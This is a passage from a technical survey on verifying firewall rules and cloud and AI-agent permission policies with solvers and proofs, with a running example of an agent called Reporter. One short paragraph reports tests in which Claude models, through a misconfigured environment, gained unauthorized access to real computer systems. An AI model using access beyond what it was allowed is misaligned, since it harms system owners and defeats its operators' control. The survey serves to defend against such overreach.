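The contracts were particularly useful for an old list of more than 3,000 rules at the edge of the network. Nobody fully understood the list, and updates had caused outages. The engineers wrote contracts for the traffic they did understand and treated the rest as open. They then simplified the list in steps, checked every step against the contracts, and added new contracts as they learned more. They cut the list to fewer than 1,000 lines without a major outage. An operator who inherits an agent policy could also start with a partial statement of intent. The check doesn't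 test traffic that no contract covers, so unintended access could remain there.

Jayaraman and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, report that SecGuru stopped several incorrect changes, but don't say how many or how serious the changes were. SecGuru's long use in Azure is good evidence that such checks are practical, but weaker evidence of how many incidents they prevent.

eBay's *Safe ACL Change through Model-based Analysis* describes a plan to reorganize the list of rules at the border of the company's network. The new list had to be equivalent to the old one, and people could not reliably check this by reading hundreds of changed lines at a time.

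### A proof that covers the analyzer

FIREMAN, Margrave and SecGuru are ordinary programs, so a bug could make them give a wrong answer. Cornelius Diekmann and colleagues addressed this risk for iptables by using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their analysis is correct for any rule set it accepts. *Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017) describes the result, which includes a routine, also proved correct, for printing IPv6 addresses.

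Iptables needs careful treatment because its rules don't form a simple list. A rule can send a packet to a separate list, called a chain, and a rule there can send it back:

```
main list:     1. from 10.0.0.0/8: go to OFFICE
               2. accept port 23
               3. deny everything
OFFICE chain:  1. port 23: return to the main list
               2. accept everything
```

When the office chain returns a packet for port 23, the packet goes back to the main list, where rule 2 accepts it. A translator might mistake "return" for "deny", since the office chain accepts everything else. Diekmann's method first turns such chains into one flat list with the same behavior. It then divides all internet addresses into groups that the firewall treats alike for a given service and draws a graph of which groups can connect to which. An administrator can check the graph against what they intended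 more easily than they can check the rules. The analysis covers filtering but not address rewriting.

Some iptables conditions have no counterpart in a simpler model, such as a limit on the number of connections per minute. An analysis can still give a one-sided guarantee if it handles each such rule according to the direction it wants to prove:

| Original rule | To allow at least as much | To allow no more |
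|---|---|---|
| accept remote logins, up to 3 a minute | accept all remote logins | leave the rule out |
| deny test messages above 10 a second | leave the rule out | deny all test messages |

*Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (Diekmann et al., 2016) includes a translation from iptables to Cisco's language that drops no more packets than the original rule set. This is the guarantee in the middle column, which protects against lost connections. A translator meant to confine an agent needs the guarantee in the right-hand column. Either guarantee can be described as "proved correct", so an operator has to find out which one a translator provides.

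### Moving a firewall to another system

When a company replaces its firewalls, it often has the old rules but no reliable statement of what they were for. A translator that works line by line can go wrong even between two simple lists. Yuan and colleagues note that the BSD packet filter, pf, applies the last matching rule. For a plain list, reversing the order gives a first-match list with the same meaning:

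```
last-match:                      first-match:
deny everything                  deny port 3127
accept tcp from 192.168.0.0/16   accept tcp from 192.168.0.0/16
deny port 3127                   deny everything
```

If the translator keeps the original order, the new firewall's first rule denies everything.

In *Transcompiling Firewalls*, Bodei and colleagues (2018) first convert the old configuration into an intermediate language with a precise mathematical meaning. From this they work out what the firewall does, regardless of how its rules are written, and then generate a configuration for the new system. Their tool handles iptables and two BSD firewalls, ipfw and pf.

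The middle stage produces a table of the accepted packets. For the worm example, it would look like this:

| Source | Destination | Port | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192.168.* | any | any | TCP |
| 192.168.* | any | 53 | UDP |

The order of the rows doesn't matter, because each one only accepts packets, and the table has no hidden rules. The table doesn't include the prohibition on port 3127 because the firewall never enforced it. A faithful translation would carry this mistake into the new system, so the administrator needs to read the table before compiling it.

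*Language-Independent Synthesis of Firewall Policies* (Bodei, Degano and colleagues, 2018) uses the solver Z3 to produce these tables. On real configurations, their tool took minutes to produce the table for a complex policy and seconds to answer a specific question. It can also show in a table what an update changes. In a later version by Bodei, Ceragioli and colleagues (2021), administrators can edit the table itself and compile it for the system they choose, so the table becomes the source policy and nobody needs to maintain the low-level rules by hand.

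If a firewall rewrites addresses, the set of packets it allows no longer describes it completely, because two firewalls could accept the same packets and send them to different machines. Its meaning is better described as a function that takes a packet and returns either "deny" or the packet as it leaves the firewall. *From Firewalls to Functions and Back*, by Ceragioli, Galletta and Tempesta, continues the translation work in this direction. A gateway that removes confidential text from an agent's email before sending it would need the same kind of definition.

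Rewriting also affects what a firewall can express. Suppose the old system checks a packet's source before rewriting it, while the new one can check it only afterwards:

| Sender | Source before rewriting | Source after rewriting | Intended decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 192.168.1.2 | 10.1.1.1 | accept |
| Contractor | 192.168.4.7 | 10.1.1.1 | deny |

Firewall systems process packets in different orders and offer different features, so a policy that works on one may have no exact equivalent on another. For example, if the new system rewrites two people's addresses to the same address before applying its rules, no list of rules can accept one person's packets and deny the other's. The translator then has to narrow or split the policy, unless some feature preserves the difference, such as a label attached before the rewriting.

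Supporting many languages also makes the analyzer harder to get right. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) reviewed their experience with a tool that models the configurations of many vendors' network devices. They found that most errors came from the variety of language features and the undocumented ways those features interact, rather than from vendors' software updates, the source people usually expect.

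### What carries over to agents

An agent's compiled policy is also a finite set of rules, so the main firewall checks apply to it with little change. A checker can look for rules that never apply, compare a translation with its source, and show the effect of an edit. In the first-match translation of the Reporter policy, the permission for /reports/ hid part of the payroll prohibition. The prohibition still applied to other agents, so this would be a warning rather than an error under FIREMAN's categories, and an operator who looked only at errors would miss it.

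Change-impact analysis may be the most useful of these methods for agents, because operators will often adjust permissions after an agent fails at a task. Suppose an operator changes `*@example.com` to `*` so that Reporter can email a supplier. A test with the supplier's address would pass, but change-impact analysis would show that Reporter can now email any address.

Agent requests are harder to handle than packets. The five header fields of an ordinary packet each have a fixed length and a standard numerical form, and together they take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A tool call can contain a path or message of almost any length. FIREMAN's guarantee that it will always reach a correct answer depends on the number of possible packets being finite, so it doesn't extend to every agent policy.

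Diekmann's grouping of addresses suggests a partial remedy. However many paths exist, a particular policy can tell only a limited number of groups apart. The Reporter policy divides them into three:

| Group of paths | Example | May Reporter read it? |
|---|---|---|
| under /reports/payroll/ | /reports/payroll/may | no |
| elsewhere under /reports/ | /reports/q1 | yes |
| everywhere else | /etc/passwd | no |

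To compare two policies, the checker must group paths by the conditions in both. If the star in the translation doesn't match slashes, the payroll group splits in two, with /reports/payroll/may in one part and /reports/payroll/2026/may in the other. The checker then needs to compare only one path from each group, though the solver still has to find which groups contain any paths. Tool designers can make that easier by replacing free text with fixed choices where possible, such as a list of approved recipients.

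Even for those fields, a firewall-style proof covers only what the rules examine. A packet filter that allows web traffic doesn't inspect its contents. Reporter's mail rule similarly checks the address but not the text, so even if a proof showed that the rule reached the gateway intact, Reporter could still send Alice the contents of any file it had read.

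## Finding access the author did not intend

Comparing a compiled policy with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source itself, because a faithful translation reproduces the mistake in every enforcement language. The Reporter policy, for example, allows a read of the salary table at /reports/q1-salaries, which its author would have refused.

Unintended grants differ from translation errors, though the two are easy to confuse. In a translation error, the compiled policy and its source give different decisions on the same request. Unintended grants also differ from excess privilege, which is access that the author granted deliberately but the agent never needs.

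| What Reporter can do | Source allows it? | Author would refuse it? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| read /reports/q1-salaries | yes | yes | unintended grant |
| read /reports/payroll/may, after a bad translation | no | yes | translation error and unintended grant |
| mail alice@EXAMPLE.COM, after a translation that ignores case | no | no | translation error |
| mail anyone at example.com, though it only ever writes to Alice | yes | no | excess privilege |

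A solver can find translation errors by comparing the two policies, and a log of the permissions an agent has used can help identify those it may not need. But recognizing an unintended grant requires someone who knows whether the author would have allowed it.

### Files left open to everyone

Much of the evidence on how often people make these mistakes comes from cloud storage, because researchers can test it from outside. Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. In 2018 new buckets were private by default, so if a bucket was public, somebody had usually changed its settings.

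Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, tried almost 8.8 million possible bucket names, taken from dictionary words, links on popular websites and records of internet address lookups, and found 240,461 real buckets. They tested whether strangers could read a bucket by requesting only the headers of up to 30 files, and whether strangers could write to it by trying to save a new file that warned the owner.

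| What anyone could do | Buckets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| list the files | 34,145 | 14.20% |
| read at least some of them | 27,492 | 11.43% |
| write new files | 6,599 | 2.74% |

Many of the readable buckets were probably public on purpose, since websites often store their pictures in public buckets. Public write access is harder to justify. Continella and colleagues found 175 websites that loaded content from writable buckets, so an attacker could have changed what visitors saw.

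They also found 3,446 buckets whose permissions a stranger could rewrite. Of these, 101 did not let strangers read the files, but an attacker could have changed the permissions to allow it, copied the files and then restored the old permissions.

Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, guessed bucket names with methods borrowed from password cracking and collected 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. In 10.6% of the public ones, file names suggested sensitive contents such as private keys or database copies. They blame Amazon's high error rate partly on its complicated permissions, with over 100 possible actions compared with Google's 14. Their figures only partly support this, because Alibaba has just three settings, yet 70 of the 123 public Alibaba buckets whose permissions they could read were open to writing. Complexity better explains the private buckets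 with rewritable permissions, which they found only at Amazon.

An owner's response to a reported leak is better evidence of intent than a file name. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, started from a list of 453,296 open buckets and searched about nine million files of types that often contain passwords or access keys. They tested the credentials they found, and 215 still worked. They reported 160 of these to the owners, who fixed 95. An owner who fixes a leak after hearing about it probably never intended it. The 215 are a minimum, because the researchers looked only for credentials they could test without causing harm.

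Some owners don't notice warnings. Cable and colleagues found messages from strangers in 4,769 public buckets. Many of the messages told the owner that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterward.

The newest count comes from Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software and benefits from alarming people. *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found 535,480 buckets whose files anyone could list. These buckets held 250,563 files with "salary" in their names. The company did not count private buckets, so its figures don't show whether the error rate has risen or fallen since 2018.

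### People writing and reading rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another had a model review them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

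The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their block rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions while the agent was working. Users had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

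Those 15 are the closest thing in the study to unintended grants in a written policy. It is uncertain whether they were unintended, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and some participants may not have minded those actions. Still, the result suggests that asking users to write the rules doesn't guarantee tighter limits.

Reading rules is hard too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) asked people to review changes to cloud policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time when reading the policy text and 93% when using PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes what a policy allows.

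Vatsa and colleagues also tested how well language models could read a policy and predict its decisions. They gave each model 587 policies with 20 sample requests apiece, half of which the policy allowed, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models predicted between 59% and 68% of the decisions correctly. Grok 3 did best, but it is now an old model, so current ones may do much better.

### More access than an agent needs

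Measurements of agents mostly concern excess privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a user who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The paper also cites one company's analysis of several clouds, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

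These figures depend on how need is defined. An account that restores backups may go unused for years and still need its permissions when a disk fails. Need is especially hard to define for agents. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that applications built on the Model Context Protocol often have excessive privileges. It points out that a phone app has a fairly clear purpose, whereas these applications connect an agent to whatever the next task requires.

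Excess privilege matters even if nobody has misused it, because an attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection gets all of its access. It can also grow to include access that the policy's author did not intend. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers over 90 tools, and nearly all the programs that connect agents to such servers enable new tools automatically. If the server's developers add a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can use it before the user knows it exists.

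The environment around an agent can also be misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fault was in a third party's test environment, and the models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

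### A fixed definition of "public"

When nobody has written down what a policy should allow, a checker can at least look for access that people seldom want. AWS's analyzer Zelkova has a built-in definition of public access for this purpose. One of its conditions is that the policy accepts requests from more than a set number of internet addresses. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains how to check this condition.

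Counting addresses catches policies that avoid the word "everyone":

```
allow  from 0.0.0.0/1      (addresses that start with 0 to 127)
allow  from 128.0.0.0/1    (addresses that start with 128 to 255)
```

Two rules that each cover half of the internet's 32-bit addresses together let in all of them. SMT solvers are not built for counting, but D'Antoni and colleagues found two ways to express a limit on the number of allowed addresses as a single formula that ordinary solvers accept. The check took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

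A check based on a fixed definition of public access misses narrow mistakes. If a policy shares the payroll folder with one wrong company, the check passes because the folder isn't public. The check also can't distinguish a leak from a website that ought to be public, so someone has to approve exceptions.

Checking for public access is the wrong test for many agent policies, since an agent like Reporter is a single known user. An operator could choose other kinds of access to forbid everywhere, and a good candidate is an agent's ability to change its own permissions. Refusing a read does little good if the requester can undo the refusal, as with the 101 buckets whose permissions could be rewritten.

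### A summary of who has access

Instead of asking whether a policy is correct, a tool can list who has access and let the owner judge. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service launched in December 2019, does this with a method that Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain with a small example:

```
allow  if the network is A or B
allow  if the organization is 2
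deny   if the network is B and the organization is not 1
```

There are far too many possible requests to list, but this policy mentions only two networks and two organizations. The tool can treat all other networks alike, and all other organizations alike, which leaves nine cases:

| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | allow | allow | allow |
| Network B | allow | refuse | refuse |
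| Any other | refuse | allow | refuse |

Listing the five allowed cases would be accurate but longer than necessary. For instance, the whole first row can be summarized as "anyone on network A has access." The number of cases also grows very quickly with more fields.

The method therefore starts with the broadest possible statement and narrows it only when it has to:

1. It considers "anyone has access". Zelkova checks a request from some other network and some other organization, and the policy refuses it. The statement is too broad, so the tool tries four narrower ones, each of which fixes one network or one organization.
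2. "Anyone on network A" holds even for an organization that the policy doesn't mention, so the tool reports it. It reports "anyone in organization 2" for the same kind of reason. The statements about network B and organization 1 are still too broad.
3. The only remaining case that the two reported statements don't cover is network B with organization 1. The policy allows it, so the tool reports that too.

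The tool needs six questions to produce the three statements the owner sees, while checking every case would take nine. Backes and colleagues prove that every allowed request falls under at least one statement, so if the owner is happy with all three, the policy allows nothing the owner would object to.

A statement may also cover requests that the policy refuses. "Anyone in organization 2" includes people on network B, to whom the policy denies access. This keeps the list short and free of exceptions, but the method would report that Reporter can read files under /reports/ whether or not the payroll prohibition was in place. An owner who remembered the payroll folder would have to object in both cases, and an owner who forgot about it would get no reminder.

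The summary is only as specific as the names the author wrote in the policy. The name q1-salaries isn't one of them, so the summary can't mention the salary table.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on policies in real use. They picked 1,387 at random and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible statements. For 85% of those, the summary contained at most half of the possible statements, and for 64% at most a fifth. All but one of the policies took less than 0.43 seconds per statement. The summaries were therefore short and quick to produce, but these figures don't measure how often an owner who reads one notices a mistake.

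PolicySummarizer keeps exceptions in its descriptions, which makes them more exact and harder to simplify. In one example, a musician wants to publish songs and lyrics from a bucket. The musician starts with one rule that lets everyone read everything and another that denies everyone that access, so nobody can read anything. The musician then exempts the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another from the second rule.

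To describe the result, PolicySummarizer builds an automaton that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows, then turns it into a pattern. The pattern is over 4,000 characters long, so a language model rewrites it as a short one with two parts, one for each folder. A program then measures how much the short pattern and the long one overlap. If the overlap is below a limit set by the user, the tool shows the long pattern instead. Across policies for three cloud providers, the average overlap was 93%.

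### No new access

If people already accept the current policy, a checker can apply the inclusion check used for translations to the next version, with the current policy as the reference instead of a statement of intent.

Vatsa and colleagues took 41 policies from user forums, generated altered versions by program and compared 546 pairs:

| Altered version compared with the original | Pairs |
|---|---|
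| more permissive | 302 |
| less permissive | 48 |
| incomparable | 44 |
| equivalent | 126 |
| no answer in time | 26 |

A "no new access" check would reject the 302 more permissive versions and the 44 incomparable ones. With this check, reviewers could also skip the 126 edits that changed only the wording. Because a program made the edits, these counts don't measure how often human edits widen a policy.

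The check inherits every mistake in the reference. If the old policy let Reporter read q1-salaries, every later version can allow it too and still pass. When someone approves an exception, it becomes part of the next reference, and people may never review it again.

A comparison of the old and new policies can pass even though the agent's access has grown. Suppose a rule permits every tool on the GitHub server, and the server gains a tool for deleting repositories. The old and new policies are identical, so the solver finds no difference. To catch this, the operator has to compare what the old policy permits on the old list of tools with what the new policy permits on the new list. Alternatively, the operator can prevent it by permitting tools by name.

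### Rules that make no difference

An author normally writes a rule because it should change something. A checker can remove one rule at a time and ask the solver whether any decision changes. This extends the search for hidden rules in firewalls to languages where order doesn't matter, and it can catch some spelling mistakes. Here are two faulty versions of Reporter's payroll prohibition:

```
forbid reads under /report/payroll/    ("reports" has lost its s)
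forbid reads under /reports/payrol/    ("payroll" has lost an l)
```

Both versions of the rule leave the salaries open, but the checker reports only the first. No permission covers /report/, so Cedar would refuse those reads anyway, and removing the rule changes nothing. The second version overlaps with the permission for /reports/. Removing it would change the decision on /reports/payrol/may, so the checker accepts it even though no such folder exists.

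The solver can check a whole policy in the same way. If it finds no request that the policy allows, the policy is useless, and if it finds none that the policy refuses, the policy provides no protection. Of the 587 policies used to test PolicySummarizer, 41 allowed no requests, like the musician's first attempt.

Some rules that make no difference are worth keeping. A rule against reading /etc/ has no effect on Reporter today, but it would block the read if someone later added an overly broad permission. An operator who deleted every reported rule would lose such precautions.

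### Counting what a policy allows

When two policies are both too wide, an engineer may want to know which is worse. Some tools compare them by counting the requests each one allows. Since a path can have any length, the count is infinite unless the tool sets a limit. Vatsa and colleagues limited the length to 100 characters for AWS policies and 250 for the other two providers, and used only printable characters.

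The trouble is that such a count treats every possible name as equally important. The prefix `/reports/payroll/` is eight characters longer than `/reports/`, and there are 95 printable characters. The payroll folder therefore accounts for about one in 95⁸ of the possible paths under /reports/:

1 / 95⁸ ≈ 1 / 6,600,000,000,000,000

Allowing access to the payroll folder would barely change the count, while widening the mail rule from one recipient to all of example.com would increase it enormously but may do much less harm.

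PolicySummarizer's safeguard has the same weakness, because it measures overlap by counting strings. If the language model left the payroll exception out of its short pattern, the two patterns would still overlap almost perfectly, and the tool would accept a description with an important error about the payroll folder.

Counts are more informative when the items counted actually exist. The limit on internet addresses works fairly well because a computer can use an address. For an agent, an operator could count the existing files it can read, the people it can write to or the tools that can change something. With 16 such tools and 50 repositories, the GitHub token in the earlier example gives an agent 800 combinations of tool and repository. That number doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but a user who sees it may choose a narrower token.

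### Guarantees that survive later additions

Several people may add rules to the same policy. Reporter can't read /etc/passwd today because no rule permits it, so a single new permission would give it access. The payroll folder would stay closed whatever permissions were added, because an existing rule prohibits access and prohibitions override permissions in Cedar.

Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, calls a property robust if it holds in the current policy and in every policy that results from adding rules to it. For refusals in Cedar, the test is simple. The checker looks for a request that should stay refused and that no prohibition matches:

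```
read under /reports/payroll/  and  no prohibition matches:  unsat
read /etc/passwd              and  no prohibition matches:  sat
```

Adding rules to the policy will not undo the payroll refusal, but access to /etc/passwd is refused only as long as no rule permits it. If the operator wants to keep that access blocked, someone has to write a rule prohibiting it.

Gheorghiu's method covers more general policies, in which rules derive conclusions from facts, and it can handle decisions that nobody has made yet. In one example, Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, and the organizers want to know in advance that the chair won't be able to review a certain paper. The checker temporarily adds the fact that Alice is the chair and tries to prove the restriction from the rules, then does the same for Bob and Carol. If Dave becomes a candidate later, only his case needs a new proof. The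 definition refers to infinitely many future policies, but Gheorghiu proves that this kind of search gives the right answer for all of them.

The guarantee assumes that nobody removes or weakens a rule and that new rules never cancel old conclusions. The second assumption fails for permissions in Cedar, where a new prohibition can take away access that Reporter has today. As long as people only add rules, an operator can therefore guarantee that Reporter will never read the payroll files, but not that it will keep its access to the quarterly reports.

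### Whether simpler checks are enough

All of these methods require software that models a policy language precisely, and some people doubt that this is worth the effort. In 2022, a student who had built a simplified version of Zelkova gave a talk called *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec. The talk used examples of individual policies to argue that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". It also warned that a proof is only as good as its specification, and that Zelkova's way of comparing policies makes broad specifications hard to write. The speaker still encouraged organizations to use such tools, with modest expectations.

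The storage studies give this view some support. Continella and colleagues found thousands of writable buckets without a solver, by trying to write to them. Many of the firewall errors that Wool counted were just as obvious. AWS's own sample also supports the view, because 1,222 of its 1,387 policies had fewer than ten possible statements about access, few enough for a program to go through one at a time.

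Backes and colleagues reply that searching policies for suspicious text gives wrong answers in both directions, because the effect of one rule depends on the others. They add that tools based on access logs can take months to find a problem, since a log contains only requests that somebody has made. The musician's policies make the point about text well. Suppose a simple check raises an alarm whenever a rule allows everyone in without a condition:

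| Policy | Who can read what | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| allow everyone, deny everyone | nobody can read anything | alarm |
| allow everyone, deny all but songs and lyrics | everyone can read the songs and lyrics | alarm |
| allow everyone | everyone can read everything | alarm |
| allow each half of the internet's addresses | everyone can read everything | no alarm |

The check gives the same answer for a useless policy, a correct one and a disastrous one, and it misses another disastrous policy entirely. A programmer could add special cases for denials and address ranges, but with enough of them the simple check would become an untested model of the policy language.

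To settle the matter, we would need to know how often the two kinds of check disagree on policies in real use, and which answer the policies' owners say is right. Neither side has that data. The talk's examples can't show how common difficult policies are. Backes and colleagues measured the length and speed of their summaries but did not run a text-matching tool on the same policies. The user study of PolicySummarizer is the most direct evidence that formal analysis helps people, but it compared the tool with reading raw text, which is a weak baseline.

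Whether a solver is worth using probably depends on the policy. If the policy has a few permissions and no prohibitions, each permission can be judged separately, and a solver adds little. Reporter's policy already has a prohibition that excludes some of what a permission allows, and its compiled versions may have to work together across several enforcement points. A text search would have trouble with either. Where a solver-based tool already exists for the language, as for IAM and Cedar, the check is fast enough that there is little reason to skip it.

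Comparing policies can't show what a tool's code does, because a policy doesn't describe it. Sometimes only simpler methods are available. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a method that searches the code of tool servers for known patterns of risky capabilities, then runs the servers in a sandbox with many test inputs and watches what they do. This can reveal that a tool described as a file reader also opens network connections.

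The solver checks would not report the salary table, /reports/q1-salaries, because nothing in the policy distinguishes it from any other report. The best hope of finding it is a simple search. An operator could list the files that Reporter can read today, search their names for words like "salary", much as Mysterium did with public buckets, and show the matches to the policy's author.

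## Whether the translator and the checker can be trusted

A solver's proof that a translation protects Reporter's payroll folder applies only to the formulas the solver was given. If an encoder encodes the star in `/reports/payroll/*` incorrectly, the solver can produce a valid proof about the wrong policy, and the operator may install a translation that exposes the salaries. The operator therefore needs evidence that the translator, the checker, or both can be trusted.

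### Proving the translator, checking its output, or testing

A verified compiler is a translator with a proof that it is correct for every input. The proof uses mathematical models of the source and target languages to show that any policy and its translation give the same decision on any request, so nobody has to check each policy's translation separately.

Translation validation checks each of a translator's outputs against its input. One example was the solver comparison between Reporter's source policy and its first-match translation. The translator can be any program, even a language model, because the check doesn't depend on how the translator works.

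Differential testing runs two implementations on many inputs and looks for disagreements. It proves nothing about untested inputs, but it can test the real engine, including behavior that the mathematical models leave out.

| | What it proves | What users still have to trust | What to redo when a language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | every translation is right | the models of both languages, the proof checker | the model and the affected proofs |
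| Translation validation | this translation is right | the encoders, the solver, the effect mapping | the encoder, then the check on every policy |
| Differential testing | nothing | the choice of inputs, the reference implementation | the input generator, then the tests |

Suppose the * wildcard in the target language doesn't match slashes, so a prohibition on reading payroll reports, copied unchanged, misses /reports/payroll/2026/may. An engineer trying to prove the compiler correct would get stuck here and find the mistake. Translation validation would return the path as a counterexample. Testing would find the mistake only if the test generator produced a payroll path with another slash in it.

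If the target's documentation wrongly said that the star matches slashes, and engineers built their model from it, both proofs would succeed, and only a test on the real engine could reveal the error.

### SymCert: proving a checker correct

SymCert, the framework that Torlak describes, contains a verified compiler that outputs a formula for a solver. SymCert is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Developers use the framework to build analyses of Cedar policies and prove that the analyses give correct answers.

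Torlak's example is an online school with one rule, which lets any user take a course if the course is in the computer science category, "CS", and has level 100. The analysis asks whether this policy denies every request. SymCert uses four components to answer:

1. The symbolic compiler turns the rule into a formula about an unknown course, which must belong to "CS" and have level 100. The formula also records whether evaluating the rule would cause an error.
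2. The symbolic authorizer combines the formulas for all the rules into one that is true exactly when Cedar would allow the request.
3. The hierarchy enforcer adds Cedar's ban on circular groups, but only for the users, courses and categories that the rules can refer to.
4. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the counterexample extractor turns them into an ordinary Cedar request with its data.

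The last step is difficult because the solver's answer may not be valid Cedar data. In the example, the answer puts every possible course in both "CS" and a category called "All", and it makes "All" a member of itself. Real Cedar data is finite and can't contain such a loop. The extractor keeps only the memberships that affect the rules and copies out the few items that the request needs. The result is a request from Alice to take a course called "Lean 101". Removing the loop doesn't affect the decision because the rule doesn't depend on what "All" belongs to.

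For the compiler to be correct, two ways of evaluating a policy must agree. One is to run the policy on a request. The other is to compile it into a formula and then fill in the request's values. An earlier attempt to prove this directly took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and the proof was difficult to maintain. SymCert proves two simpler facts:

```
compile, then fill in the values  =  fill in the values, then compile
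compile with all values known     =  the answer that Cedar gives
```

The proof that combines them is four lines long. Torlak also proves that the enforcer never excludes a realistic counterexample and that the extractor always produces a realistic one. For the school's analysis, these results give two guarantees:

| Answer | Guarantee | Name |
|---|---|---|
| "proved" | the policy denies every request with well-formed data | soundness |
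| a counterexample | its data is well-formed and the policy allows it | completeness |

Both guarantees assume that the solver is correct. SymCert doesn't check the solver's reasoning.

The proofs caught subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors. Cedar skips a forbid rule that causes an error. If an encoder treated that rule as matching, the checker could report that a payroll file was protected when Reporter could read it.

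### What the proofs cost

Torlak reports the effort from detailed time logs:

| Part of SymCert | Lines of code | Hours | Lines of proof | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and supporting code | 1,377 | 81 | 16,538 | 327 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 1 | 411 | 11 |
| Hierarchy enforcer and extractor | 280 | 29 | 4,798 | 167 |
| Solver interface (trusted) | 566 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,239 | 158 | 21,747 | 505 |

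The 505 hours of proof are about three months of full-time work for one person, but most of this work doesn't have to be repeated for each new analysis. Developers wrote five analyses from an AWS service in under an hour and proved them correct in another seven hours. The analyses check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy includes another, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies allow no request in common.

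A demonstration tool ran these checks on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In each application, the median time was under 20 milliseconds to build a formula and under 40 milliseconds to solve it. The tool reported possible mistakes in three of the eight, where one rule hid another or made it redundant. Example policies tend to be small and tidy, so these times may not hold for a large company's policies.

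Changes to Cedar require more proofs, and the work involved varies widely. Adding types with a fixed list of values took 22 lines and a few minutes, because SymCert already handled something similar. Adding tags, which are named values attached to a user or resource, took four days. Adding dates took a developer new to Lean eight days, compared with 26 days to add them to Cedar's own formal model.

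The production service runs a Rust version of SymCert and its analyses, not the proved Lean code. AWS developers wrote the Rust version because Rust is better suited to production software, and every day they test it against the Lean version on random inputs. When the service reports that two policies are equivalent, the user relies on a proof about the Lean program and on tests showing that the Rust program behaves the same way.

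### What testing found in Cedar, and what it missed

Cedar's developers check its decision engine with the same combination of proof and testing, which *How We Built Cedar* calls verification-guided development. They write a short model in Lean, prove properties of it, write the production engine separately in Rust, and compare the two on millions of random policies and requests. Among other things, they have proved that a matching forbid rule always overrides permit rules and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

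The developers could have deployed the Lean model itself without losing speed, since its median time in testing was 6 microseconds and the Rust engine's was 10. But they were concerned that few programmers know Lean, that it lacks useful libraries, and that they would have to debug the C code it generates. They also judged that the tools for proving Rust programs correct were not yet good enough.

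The proofs led the developers to four bugs in Cedar's validator, the program that checks policies against a schema. Random testing found 21 more bugs in various parts of Cedar. Comparing the model with the production code revealed 10 of these, and testing properties of the production code directly revealed the other 11. One such property is that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

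Some of the ten were mistakes in the model, so the tests improved the specification as well as the product. In one case, the model and the engine measured the length of a string in different units, such as bytes and characters. The developers concluded that the string-length feature would confuse users and dropped it.

The errors that the tests missed are more worrying for anyone who relies on them:

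| Error | Why testing missed it |
|---|---|
| the engine evaluated `in`, the test for group membership, incorrectly | no test happened to trigger it |
| the validator never finished on certain inputs | such inputs were very unlikely to come up |
| the parser crashed on some malformed policies | the generators produced only well-formed policies |
| the validator checked policies made from templates incorrectly | no test used that feature |

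An error in the `in` operator is especially serious because it can put a user in the wrong group and grant access. Developers tried to prove that the validator always finished and found that it sometimes did not.

The number of tests is also a poor measure of their quality. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (Hietala, 2023) reports about 100 million tests a night. But in a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

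### Replacing AWS's authorization engine

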